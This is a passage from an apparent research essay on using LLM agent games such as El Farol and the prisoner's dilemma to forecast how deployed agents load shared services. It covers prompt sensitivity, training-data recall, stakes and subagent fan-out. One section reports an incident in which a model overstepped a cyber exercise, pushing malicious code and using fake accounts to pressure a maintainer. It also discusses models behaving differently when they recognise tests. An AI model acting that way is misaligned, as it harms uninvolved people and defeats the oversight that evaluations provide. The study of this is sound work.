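Formatting had a large effect in the top row, but a broader survey found that it affected results less often than other changes to the prompt or set-up. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 open-weight models in several games. Changes that only rearranged existing information had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to the content of the prompt or other parts of the set-up, such as a new persona or a shorter memory, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

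Most of the altered conditions had only ten runs per model, so smaller effects could have gone undetected. A few of the eight detected effects were very large. For example, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

Paraphrasing can also reverse the direction of an effect. *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) compared simulated drug users under two housing conditions, using 224 profiles and two wordings of the prompt. The direction of the difference was the same under both wordings for 32.1% to 100% of profiles, depending on the model and the outcome. The low figures partly reflect differences that appeared or vanished rather than reversed, but they are still a reason to check several wordings before forecasting even the direction of an effect, which ought to be easier to predict than its size.

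Prompt wording can have a larger effect when agents play each other. Switching the prompt from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed strategies, but by 75.2 points against another copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. A likely reason for the increases is that defection in a prisoner's dilemma invites retaliation, so a small initial difference can grow as the game continues.

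Crowding should have the opposite effect, because a full bar gives agents a reason to stay home next time. It might therefore partly correct for a wording that makes agents too eager to go. But this correction can be weak, since Mori and Johnson's optimists saw the attendance figures and still overloaded the bar in 89% of rounds.

### Small shifts near a threshold

Overload depends on whether demand crosses a line, which can turn a small change in behaviour into a large change in the overload rate. Suppose that 100 agents share a service with 60 places, and that each independently requests a place with probability p. Total demand A then roughly follows a normal distribution, so

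$$P(A>60)\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{60.5-100p}{\sqrt{100\,p(1-p)}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table uses the variance formula for correlated agents, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two of them, and assumes that demand still follows a roughly normal distribution.

| Request probability | Average demand | Overload rate, independent agents | Overload rate, correlation of 0.1 |
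|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55 | 13% | 37% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 46% | 49% |
| 0.65 | 65 | 83% | 61% |

A rewording that raised the request probability from 0.55 to 0.65 would increase average demand by less than a fifth but raise the overload rate among independent agents from 13% to 83%. In the bar with three players and one place, the same change would raise the overload rate only from 57% to 72%. The effect becomes sharper as the population grows, because random differences between agents increasingly cancel out. With 10,000 independent agents and 6,000 places, raising the request probability from 0.59 to 0.61 would increase the overload rate from about 2% to about 98%.

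Correlation between agents weakens the effect, because demand that varies widely exceeds capacity fairly often at any of these averages. If the agents are independent, spare capacity can remove the effect almost entirely. With 80 places instead of 60, the service would be overloaded in fewer than one round in a thousand at all three probabilities in the table. With a correlation of 0.1, however, it would still be overloaded in about 6% to 16% of rounds. So prompt wording matters most for services that run close to capacity, where an experiment would have to estimate request rates to within a few percentage points to be of much use.

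The personas themselves account for most of Mori and Johnson's range from 25% to 89%. With three players, the threshold magnifies the differences between personas only slightly.

### Deployed agents have prompts too

Anyone who wants to predict the load from deployed agents should know about sensitivity to wording, even though it has so far looked like a defect in the experiments. Deployed agents also run on prompts, with text from the scaffold's developer, the operator and the user. If a few words can change how often a model requests a resource in an experiment, they can presumably do so in deployment too.

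I think this reply is largely right, and it applies even to formatting. Ye and colleagues treat a change from prose to a list as irrelevant to what they are studying, because their simulations stand in for people, who don't run on prompts. AI agents do run on prompts, which can be written as lists, so formatting is relevant when simulating them.

 

*Read and Ignore* (2026) also tested rewording, using self-directed agents in simulated public services, where they had more freedom than a game allows. The new instructions kept the same meaning. One model tested the boundaries of its environment in about three turns per run under the original wording, and in almost none under the new wording. The share of runs in which a Llama model produced anything ranged from 30% to 100%. Each combination had only ten runs, but boundary testing is a count of an agent's actions, which is closer to load than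 a choice between Go and Stay.

Nobody knows the distribution of deployed prompts. An experiment can establish that optimists overload a bar and cautious agents don't, but forecasting also requires knowing how many of each there are. As an illustration, suppose that in the service with 100 independent agents and 60 places, agents request a place with the probabilities implied by Mori and Johnson's risk-averse and optimistic groups, 0.33 and 0.79. If 50 agents are optimists, average demand is 56 and the service is overloaded in about 15% of rounds. If 65 are, average demand is 63 and the service is overloaded in about 71% of rounds. No survey of prompts is nearly precise enough to tell these two populations apart.

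The results also depend on whether agents share a prompt. If many operators write their own, eager and cautious wordings partly offset each other. If all 100 agents use one company's default prompt, they are all eager or all cautious. Average demand is then either 79, which almost always overloads the service, or 33, which almost never does. A software update that rewrites the default could switch the service from one to the other overnight.

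### Sampling many wordings

Researchers can't remove this uncertainty, but they can measure how much of it comes from wording. Running one prompt many times, the usual practice, doesn't measure this. Suppose that overload rates vary between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and between runs of the same wording with a standard deviation of 5. Thirty runs of one prompt would give an apparent standard error of 0.9 points, but as an estimate of the average across wordings, the result would have a standard error of about 15 points, no matter how many times researchers repeated the run. Thirty wordings with one run each would reduce that to 2.9 points.

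A better experiment starts by separating the game's rules from the prompt's wording. FAIRGAME keeps the payoffs in one file and the prompt templates in another, so researchers can run the same game under many descriptions. They can write variants of all four kinds by hand or generate them automatically. *Framing the Game* (2025) generated its prisoner's dilemma stories by varying features such as the topic and the type of actor, while *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tested a wide range of models with several hand-written neutral prompts.

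Researchers need to check that each variant of the prompt still describes the same game. Comprehension questions like those of Pham and colleagues are useful because a wording that makes the rules harder to follow affects comprehension as well as framing.

The next step is to run every wording with every model, several times each. This makes it possible to split the variance of the overload rate into four parts:

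$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\sigma^2_{\text{model}}+\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{wording}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}}.$$

The first two terms are the average differences between models and between wordings, the third captures wordings that affect some models more than others, and the last is the variation between identical runs. The third term may well be large. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues, the change that moved cooperation by 76 points in one model moved it by 1 point in another. If the third term dominates, a wording has no single effect that holds across models, and researchers have to test each model separately.

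Wording is not always the largest source of variation. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested three paraphrases of a prompt and four designs of simulated participant. Changing the paraphrase moved its score by at most 13.3 points, and by less than changing the design did in all four combinations of model and study. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation under the standard prompt ranged from 0% to 100% across models, so changing the wording could not have had a larger effect than changing the model.

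None of the main resource-competition experiments reports such a breakdown. Mori and Johnson come closest to having the data for one, but they did not vary persona and model independently.

Such a breakdown still describes only the wordings the researchers chose, which may look nothing like the prompts in use. To forecast load, they would have to weight each wording by the number of deployed agents with similar prompts. Outside researchers can't currently do this, but a company that deploys agents could do it for its own product, because it has the default prompt and may have a record of what its customers added.

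## Are the models reasoning about the game or recalling it?

Language models have almost certainly met El Farol, the minority game and the prisoner's dilemma in training, because textbooks, lecture notes and many papers discuss them. Contamination means that a model's training data includes the game researchers test it on, or discussion of that game. This is a problem for forecasts about deployed agents, because a model may crowd the bar in El Farol for reasons that come from writing about bars and don't apply to agents sharing a database.

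A model may know how earlier research on a game turned out and reproduce that result, even when the game has no fixed right answer to memorise. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes this point in reply to researchers who had defended their experiment on groups of interacting models by arguing that their game had no predetermined best strategy. The point also applies to El Farol. The best choice there depends on what everyone else does that night, but a model can easily memorise that average attendance in Arthur's simulations was 60.

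### How memory could distort an overload rate

A model might recall a game's *solution*. For El Farol, the best-known number is 60 out of 100. Agents that turned this into a 60% chance of going would match capacity in Arthur's bar, but three such agents would overload a bar with one place in 65% of rounds, compared with 26% for the capacity-matching baseline.

Recalling the right probability also helps only if the model can randomise its choices to match it. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues found that models typically do not randomise as an equilibrium requires, and that the strongest model almost always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If three agents each conclude that going is slightly better, all three may go every time.

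Memory of typical *human results* would push the estimate towards what people do. Mori and Johnson cite laboratory congestion games in which people's choices swung back and forth, often to extremes, and rarely settled at an equilibrium. Their own agents had some reason to expect a human crowd, since the persona prompts mentioned a bar and nothing told the agents that the other players were language models. Relying on human results could make the estimate too high or too low. In Ezaki and colleagues' two-road traffic game, people coped with crowding better than GPT agents did, so a model that imitated people there would make agents look safer than they are.

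A model might also recognise only that it has been given a game theory problem, and answer like a game theorist, assuming that everyone is selfish and calculating. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an example from the beauty contest, in which players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other would all pick 0. People's guesses average about 37, while frontier models guess around 18. In El Farol, answering this way would lead to the selfish equilibrium.

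| How each of three players chooses, with one place | Chance of going | Overload rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches capacity | 1/3 | 26% |
| Plays the selfish equilibrium | 1/2 | 50% |
| Uses Arthur's 60% | 0.6 | 65% |
| Uses Arthur's 60% but always picks the likelier action | 1 | 100% |

Most of these errors would make the simulations overestimate how often deployed agents overload the bar, if deployed agents don't make the same errors. But if the bar had room for two of the three agents, the ones that went 60% of the time would overload it in only 22% of rounds, less than the baseline's 30%.

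### Asking the model what it recognises

The easiest test is to show a model the experiment's prompt and ask which game or study it comes from and how that study ended. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* ran this test on a series of models, using the original experiment's prompt.

*Machine Spirits* (2026), which had models forecast prices in an artificial asset market, tested for recall with direct questions and a keyword search. The search checked 1,800 written justifications per model for signs of the human experiments on which the market was based, such as the researchers' names. OpenAI's o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times and a few other telltale terms once or twice each. It mostly mentioned the laboratory when working out how to maximise its earnings, not to copy the human subjects. This looks more like recognising the type of experiment than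 recalling a result.

Both methods can miss a model that recognises a game without saying so, and they can give false alarms when a model mentions something that has no effect on its choice. In the minority game, Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, and the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents mentioned it in 88% of their explanations. Yet their choices matched the obvious rule, picking side A when the number was below one half, only 52% of the time. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns more generally that models' explanations of their own reasoning are fragile. Asking a model what it recognises is therefore a useful first check, but researchers also need to change the game and see whether behaviour changes.

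### Changing the name and the story

Takata and colleagues replaced "El Farol Bar" with "Bar" in their prompt and report that this did not fundamentally change the agents' behaviour, so the name alone probably did not cause their results. But the prompt still described a bar that could become crowded, which a model can connect with El Farol without seeing the name.

Prompts for other games contain similar clues even without the game's name. Chong and colleagues' neutral prompt never mentions the minority game but includes its defining rule, that the side chosen by fewer players wins. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) withheld the name of the prisoner's dilemma but still showed the payoff matrix, which is how most textbooks introduce the game.

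A more demanding test keeps the rules and replaces the story. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) gives a formal condition for two-player games. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be one-to-one relabellings of the two players' actions. The new story f describes the same game if, for each player i and every pair of actions,

$$u_i^f(\ell_1(a_1),\ell_2(a_2))=u_i(a_1,a_2),$$

where u is the player's payoff in the original and u^f is the payoff in the new story. The definition extends easily to larger groups. To turn El Farol into an infrastructure problem, "go" becomes "send the request now", "stay" becomes "wait", and the places in the bar become slots on a server. The scores, the number of players and the information stay the same.

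Takata and colleagues made a different substitution, replacing the bar with a library. In the bar version, agents consistently gathered in groups before the bar filled up. In the library version, they mostly went in one by one, and the word "together" largely disappeared from their messages. Neither prompt told them whether to go alone or in groups, so the difference presumably came from what the model had learned about bars and libraries. They compared the timing of the gatherings and the content of the messages, which doesn't show whether the library was overcrowded more or less often than the bar.

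Mori and Johnson's paper is about energy, bandwidth and computing power, but their prompts still described a bar. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) also uses a bar, with the threshold moved to 70%. Ezaki and colleagues provide better evidence on infrastructure, because their agents crowded onto one of two servers without any mention of a bar. Language models can therefore crowd without the El Farol story. But the server task also had different rules from El Farol, so it can't show how much of the overload in the bar experiments came from the story.

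A fair test of whether models are recalling the game needs several stories about servers and several unfamiliar everyday ones, such as a ferry or a swimming pool, because behaviour can change with wording even when memory plays no part. If models behave differently in the bar story than in all the others, memory of El Farol is a likely explanation.

### Changing the rules so that the remembered answer is wrong

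A model that calculates should respond when the payoffs change, whereas one that repeats a famous answer may not. In the 70% bar, an agent earns 10 for going when there is room, −2 for going when it is crowded and 1 for staying at home. Apply these payoffs to three players and one place, and let h be the reward for staying at home. If the other two each go with probability p, a selfish player is indifferent between going and staying when

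$$10(1-p)^2-2\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]=h.$$

With h = 1, this gives p = 1/2 and an overload rate of 50%. Raising h to 7 lowers p to about 0.13 and the overload rate to about 5%. A model might go slightly less often just because staying at home sounds more attractive, so the size of the drop matters more than its direction. Mori and Johnson used one payoff rule throughout, as did Chong and colleagues, so neither experiment tests this.

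Results from other kinds of task suggest that this test would be worth running. Pham and colleagues cite a study of 11 tasks in which models performed consistently worse when researchers replaced familiar conventions with explicitly stated alternatives. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) set out to test whether models merely memorise, and found them competitive in every variation of its prisoner's dilemma tournaments. But well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, do well in many versions of that game, so models could succeed across versions by recalling those strategies.

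Teo's experiment shows how a model can respond to the general type of game but miss its details. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters played a ten-round public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, although the group as a whole gains. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less as the game goes on. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size.

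The models cooperated more when the prompt said the game would continue indefinitely than when it gave a fixed length. But they kept contributing in a round announced as the last, where game theory predicts defection. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed depth of strategic reasoning for each category of game instead of working it out from the specific game.

This interpretation is plausible for these models but hard to extend to newer ones. Weak models may fail to work out what a last round implies, whether or not they are recalling anything. Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models in which models defect in the last round of finite games. That doesn't prove they are reasoning, because last-round defection is a standard textbook lesson.

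Chong and colleagues tested more directly whether agents respond to the particular crowd they face. If the Gemini 3.1 Pro agents had worked out which side the Flash-Lite agents leaned towards and avoided it, they should have chosen the other side about 60% of the time. A shared habit unrelated to the crowd would give 50%. The agents chose the other side 54% of the time (95% interval 51% to 58%), so they seem to have used some information about the crowd, but not much.

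### Famous games and newly generated ones

Researchers can avoid memorised solutions almost entirely by having a program generate new games. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) filled the payoff tables of zero-sum games with random whole numbers and asked Qwen3.5-9B for both players' equilibrium strategies. The model had four attempts at each game, and an answer counted as a success if the players could gain little by departing from it.

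The model succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Showing it three solved examples beforehand lowered its success rate in two-action games to 10%. A rule that picks the action with the best worst-case outcome succeeded in 72% of the two-action games. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model's reported competence in textbook games comes from recall.

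The comparison is imperfect because the answer to the prisoner's dilemma is a single action, while many random zero-sum games require exact probabilities. The model also improved with training. After it trained on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded in 61% of the five-action games, none of which it had seen before.

Frontier models do far better in games they can't have memorised. Shadarevian and colleagues generated 50 two-player card games with betting. One uses an eight-card deck, lets players peek at each other's cards and deducts three points for every king at the end. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches.

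For 27 of these games, the researchers could calculate perfect play. Five frontier models nearly broke even against it, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. GPT-6 Astra chose a move with no expected loss in 99.1% of its decisions. A game's resemblance to two well-known simplified forms of poker didn't predict how closely the ranking of models it produced matched the overall ranking, which makes it less likely that the strong models were relying on remembered poker solutions. Shadarevian and colleagues point out that new games rule out memorised solutions but not general strategic knowledge, so a model could still recognise the type of game and play as a game theorist would.

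These results make it hard to argue that current frontier models only recall the game. But a model that plays a card game well may still behave badly in a crowd. A player facing a fixed equilibrium strategy loses nothing by always giving the same answer, as long as it is a best reply. In El Farol, three copies of a model that all give the same answer either overload the bar or leave it empty. Shadarevian and colleagues also found that models of similar strength agreed on identical prompts more often than models from the same company did. If similar ability produces similar answers, better reasoning could make agents crowd together even without a shared memory of El Farol.

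In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) show how to test a whole family of new games instead of a few chosen examples. They started from one game in which players request sums of money, then varied features such as the allowed range and the bonus rule. Combining all the options gave 883,320 games. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. Because the sample was random, its average results estimate those of the whole family, within a margin of error. If a few of the games were in the training data, they would make up about the same share of the sample as of the family.

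Manning and Horton argue that it is impossible in practice to guarantee that a test set contains nothing the model was trained on. Their design doesn't need that guarantee. In the new games, agents built on GPT-4o without special instructions predicted people's choices less well than agents whose instructions described different depths of strategic reasoning. This is some evidence that the model didn't reliably apply what it remembered about people to unfamiliar games without help.

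A similar family of congestion games would be easy to build. Ten group sizes, nine capacity levels, eight payoff rules, five kinds of feedback and 20 stories would give 72,000 games. Researchers could sample a few hundred, measure the overload rate in each, and check whether games close to El Farol gave unusual results.

### Would a busy server trigger the same memory?

Deployed agents run on the same kinds of model, so they have memorised the same material. If knowledge of the El Farol problem makes a model crowd the bar, one might argue that this knowledge is part of the system whose behaviour the experiment is meant to predict, and that removing it would make the experiment less realistic.

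This argument works only if a live service triggers the memory. An agent that exceeds a rate limit typically receives an error such as "429 too many requests" in the middle of a task about something else. Unlike a prompt about a bar in Santa Fe, the error doesn't include the number of players, payoffs or attendance history. It is more likely to bring up advice from programming manuals, such as waiting before trying again. That knowledge also comes from training and may well affect load, but a bar game doesn't measure it.

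The argument is stronger for agents whose job is to compete for a resource. A company might tell an agent how many other teams want the same computing cluster, how many jobs fit on it and how bad a delay would be, then ask it whether to submit a job now. This prompt is structured much like El Farol, and a capable model could recognize that.

Nobody has yet shown how much recall contributes to the published overload rates. Mori and Johnson ran no renamed or disguised version of their game, and Takata and colleagues tested new names and venues only with GPT-4o. The studies of generated games don't answer the question either, because El Farol is not zero-sum and has more than two players. Nie and colleagues leave games that are not zero-sum to future work, and Shadarevian and colleagues leave games with more than two players. The most informative missing experiment would present the same congestion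 game to current frontier models as a bar story and as several server stories, then compare how often the models exceed capacity under each story.

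## Does it matter that nothing real is at stake?

If researchers retold the El Farol game as a story about a server, no real server would slow down. When too many agents sent a request, those agents would lose a point and the script would start the next round. In deployment, an overload can delay a payroll or a patient's test results, and a capable model might behave differently if it had that information.

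For a language model, "stakes" can mean three things. *Stated stakes* are the payoffs named in the prompt, such as the +1 and −1 in Mori and Johnson's El Farol bar game. *Real stakes* are the consequences of the model's actions in the world. *Training stakes* are the rewards that shaped the model's dispositions before it played. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Losing a point in the bar game normally doesn't change the parameters, so the loss affects the model only as text in the next prompt.

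When an agent files a company's tax return, the real stakes are large, but the agent usually isn't told about them, and the stakes in its training came from other tasks.

### Why researchers can't simply pay the players

Economists who run experiments on people usually pay them according to their scores, which ties the points in the game to something the players already want. If researchers promise a model ten dollars, they only add another stake to the prompt, because the model has no expenses to spend the money on. Researchers can give an agent a real budget or a real server to use, but any loss then falls on whoever owns it.

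Models often play carefully without payment because developers train them to pursue the goal in the prompt. Yao and colleagues' unpaid bidders, for example, moved to the selfish equilibrium when the prompt told them to consider only the current round.

The bigger difficulty is that a deployed agent works to finish a task, not to maximise a score. If it fails, its operator is worse off, and if its requests slow the service down, so are other customers. In Mori and Johnson's game, a player that goes to a crowded bar loses a point itself. A deployed agent has a comparable reason to hold back only if crowding slows its own requests or makes them fail.

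### Changing the stated payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. If going to the bar is better on average than staying at home, it is still better when each point becomes a thousand. With three players, one place at the bar and payoffs of +1,000 and −1,000, selfish players who all use the same probability would still go half the time.

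*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played suspects under interrogation for ten rounds, with instructions to keep their total penalty low. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran 200 games per model at each scale. They also told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish.

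The last two columns of the table show agents' cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus their rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. "Tiny" refers to the two scales where no penalty exceeds 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Persona effect, tiny penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
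| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. Gaps as large as the real ones almost never appeared in the shuffled data.

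The models responded differently to larger penalties. Grok mostly defected when penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as penalties grew. Behavior changed mostly among the smaller penalties, and raising penalties from ordinary to very large had no consistent effect. People usually respond only modestly to higher stakes, and their behavior tends to shift in one direction within a given game.

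Han and colleagues offer four possible explanations, which their experiment can't separate. The story and the persona stay the same when the penalties change, so they may influence the models more when the penalties are tiny. Models may handle decimals such as 0.06 differently from whole numbers. Each company's later training may have given its models different habits, which might explain why Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale. Or the models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

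Misreading the prompt may also contribute. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their usual size. GPT-4o acted more selfishly as penalties shrank, while Mistral Large did so as they grew.

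These results suggest that the choice of +1 and −1 as payoffs in El Farol may matter. Payoffs of that size are at the edge of the range where the prisoner's dilemma results were least stable, although they are at least whole numbers. Nobody has run El Farol at several payoff scales, so it isn't clear whether the overload rate would change.

Changing the payoffs *relative to one another*, by contrast, changes the incentives. The earlier study included a public goods game in which three agents each chose whether to put 10 points into a pot. The script multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split it equally. A contributor got back 3.67 of its own 10 points with the lowest multiplier and 9.67 with the highest, so its net loss from contributing fell from 6.33 points to 0.33. Cooperation rose with the multiplier for all three models, in both English and Vietnamese. The averages come from only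 six to ten runs each, but the direction makes sense. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing at any of these multipliers, so the models were responding to how much they lost by being generous.

The same distinction matters for the bar. Mori and Johnson motivate their game with power grids, where overload is much worse than unused capacity, but their payoff rule deducts a single point for either mistake. Suppose that going to a crowded bar cost 10 points instead. With three players and one place, a selfish player would be indifferent between going and staying when

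$$(1-p)^2-10\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]=2p^2-1,$$

where p is each other player's probability of going. The solution is p ≈ 0.095, and the overload rate falls from 50% to about 2.5%. Whether language models would respond as strongly is unknown. But an overload rate from a game with symmetric payoffs shouldn't be used to forecast behaviour in a system where operators have told their agents that overload is a disaster.

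Many deployed agents get no such warning and no numbers. Researchers then have no correct payoff to copy, so they have to guess how an agent will weigh finishing its task against burdening a service.

### Does a model behave better when people could be hurt?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has unusually direct evidence on whether a model behaves better when it has reason to think people could be hurt. In July 2026, it gave models cybersecurity exercises with live internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that the attempt caused no real-world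 harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but its grounds were poor. One of its rarer justifications relied on activity that it had itself created in the software project. Another was that the maintainer was not on the list of forbidden targets, although nobody would think to put an uninvolved stranger on such a list.

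Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. If a false belief that no one could be hurt explained the attacks, the model should have held back in those situations.

That result makes a simple mistake less likely but doesn't rule one out, because a model's answer to a question may not reflect what guides its actions during a long task. The talk of simulation may have been a rationalisation for an attack the model would have made anyway.

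Researchers could state a real stake by adding "this is a live server" to the prompt of a resource-competition game, whether or not the statement is true. But a model may not believe it, and the replays suggest that believing it might not change the model's behaviour. A prompt can also wrongly describe a real environment as a simulation. Anthropic describes four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

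Newer models attacked far less often. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Which explanation is right matters for forecasts, because the effects of better training should carry over to deployment, whereas caution that depends on recognising a test would not.

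A cyberattack provides only limited evidence about crowding. Mythos 5 was assigned to break into something, and the harm to the maintainer was fairly obvious. An agent that sends one request too many to a busy database has no visible victim and may never consider whether the request could hurt anyone.

### How often models recognise a test

Test recognition is a model's inference, stated or not, that it is in an experiment and not in real use. Counting how often a model mentions a test misses unstated recognition, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal states. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each transcript from an automated audit of behaviour, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects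 test recognition to a concrete choice the model made.

Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Recognition could have made the model's choices kinder or more reckless than usual.

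Researchers can make a test hard for models to recognise. Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a scaffold that produced records of agent activity that none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real deployment data. Researchers running the resource-competition games have not tried to do this. Their prompts list players, rounds and payoffs, so nearly every capable model will recognise that it is playing a game and that nothing real is at stake.

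A simple formula shows why this matters. Let r be the share of runs in which agents recognise the test, $O_T$ the overload rate in those runs and $O_R$ the rate when they take the situation as real. If recognition is the only difference between the experiment and deployment, and deployed agents never suspect a test, then the experiment's error is

$$rO_T+(1-r)O_R-O_R=r(O_T-O_R).$$

If agents recognised the test in 43% of runs and this raised overload by 20 percentage points, the experiment would overestimate overload by 8.6 points. In El Farol, $r$, the share of runs in which agents recognise the test, is probably close to 1. The experiment then measures only $O_T$, the overload when agents recognise the test, and adding rounds can't help estimate $O_R$, the overload when they don't.

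### Which way the error runs

A game would overstate restraint if the model took it for a test of good behaviour. Sharing a scarce resource is a classic test of cooperation, and a model trained to be considerate may recognise the considerate answer. When the same model is given an ordinary job with a deadline, it may not see the other users or the service's capacity, and so have no cue to hold back. Training could make this worse if it rewarded finished tasks and never penalised the load they put on a service.

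AISI's other work gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they were behaving differently because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

A game would overstate *recklessness* if the model treated it as a contest. The prompt in Mori and Johnson's experiment asks for the highest possible score, and nobody is harmed when an imaginary bar is crowded. A person who bluffs at poker doesn't necessarily lie to colleagues, and a model that keeps going to the bar might be careful with a hospital's network. It might also stop and ask its operator what to do, but the game only allows it to choose Go or Stay.

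The replays are a reason not to dismiss bad results with this argument. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That advice fits attacks on a maintainer better than visits to a bar, because an agent that plays hard for points is doing what the prompt asked. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a real service.

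Recognition might also make hardly any difference. If a deployed agent's reasoning never considers that its requests use up something others need, it won't be choosing to be considerate or ruthless, and the load it creates will depend mostly on its task and scaffold.

None of the main resource-competition experiments compared agents that recognised a test with agents that didn't, so the sign of $O_T-O_R$ is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to give agents the same job on the same crowded service, with and without clues that it is a test, and check that the clues changed how often the agents recognised one. They would have to repeat the comparison for each model, because in the prisoner's dilemma the same change in stated payoffs moved some models towards cooperation and others away from it. A correction that works for Grok could therefore make a forecast about Qwen worse.

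## What decides how hard a deployed agent presses on a shared service?

In the bar game, the load is the number of models that answer Go. In deployment, a model's decision passes through software and settings that other people chose, and one decision may send a server one request or several dozen. A failed request may also be retried a moment later, whereas a player who finds the bar full waits for the next round.

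### One task from start to finish

Suppose a wholesaler uses agents to check suppliers' invoices against delivery records. A logistics company keeps the records in an online database, which many other firms' agents also use.

The wholesaler is the operator, so it decides how many agents run and when. It could check each invoice on arrival or check the whole month's batch at midnight. Both take the same number of lookups, but the batch sends them all at once. According to *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an article in the Amazon Builders' Library, scheduled jobs on different servers often run at the same time, in the first few seconds of a minute or just after midnight. Amazon's engineers could do the same work with less server capacity after they got customers to spread such jobs out.

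The model then decides what to ask for. To check 60 invoices, it might look up each record separately or, if the database allows it, request the whole month's records in one call. It can also split the job among other agents, called subagents. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code hands work to a subagent when the task matches that subagent's description, and each subagent sends its own requests. OpenAI's agents normally start subagents when a user or a project's instructions call for them, but at the top setting, Ultra, the model may delegate without being told to.

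The scaffold sets the upper limit on this fan-out. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, the default settings for its coding agent Codex in April 2026 allowed six open agent threads at once and did not let subagents start their own subagents. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (2026) describes a separate default limit of three active subagents on OpenAI's servers. In Claude Code, a script can coordinate the work instead of the model. mcp.directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel* lists the limits for such a script as 16 agents at a time and 1,000 per run.

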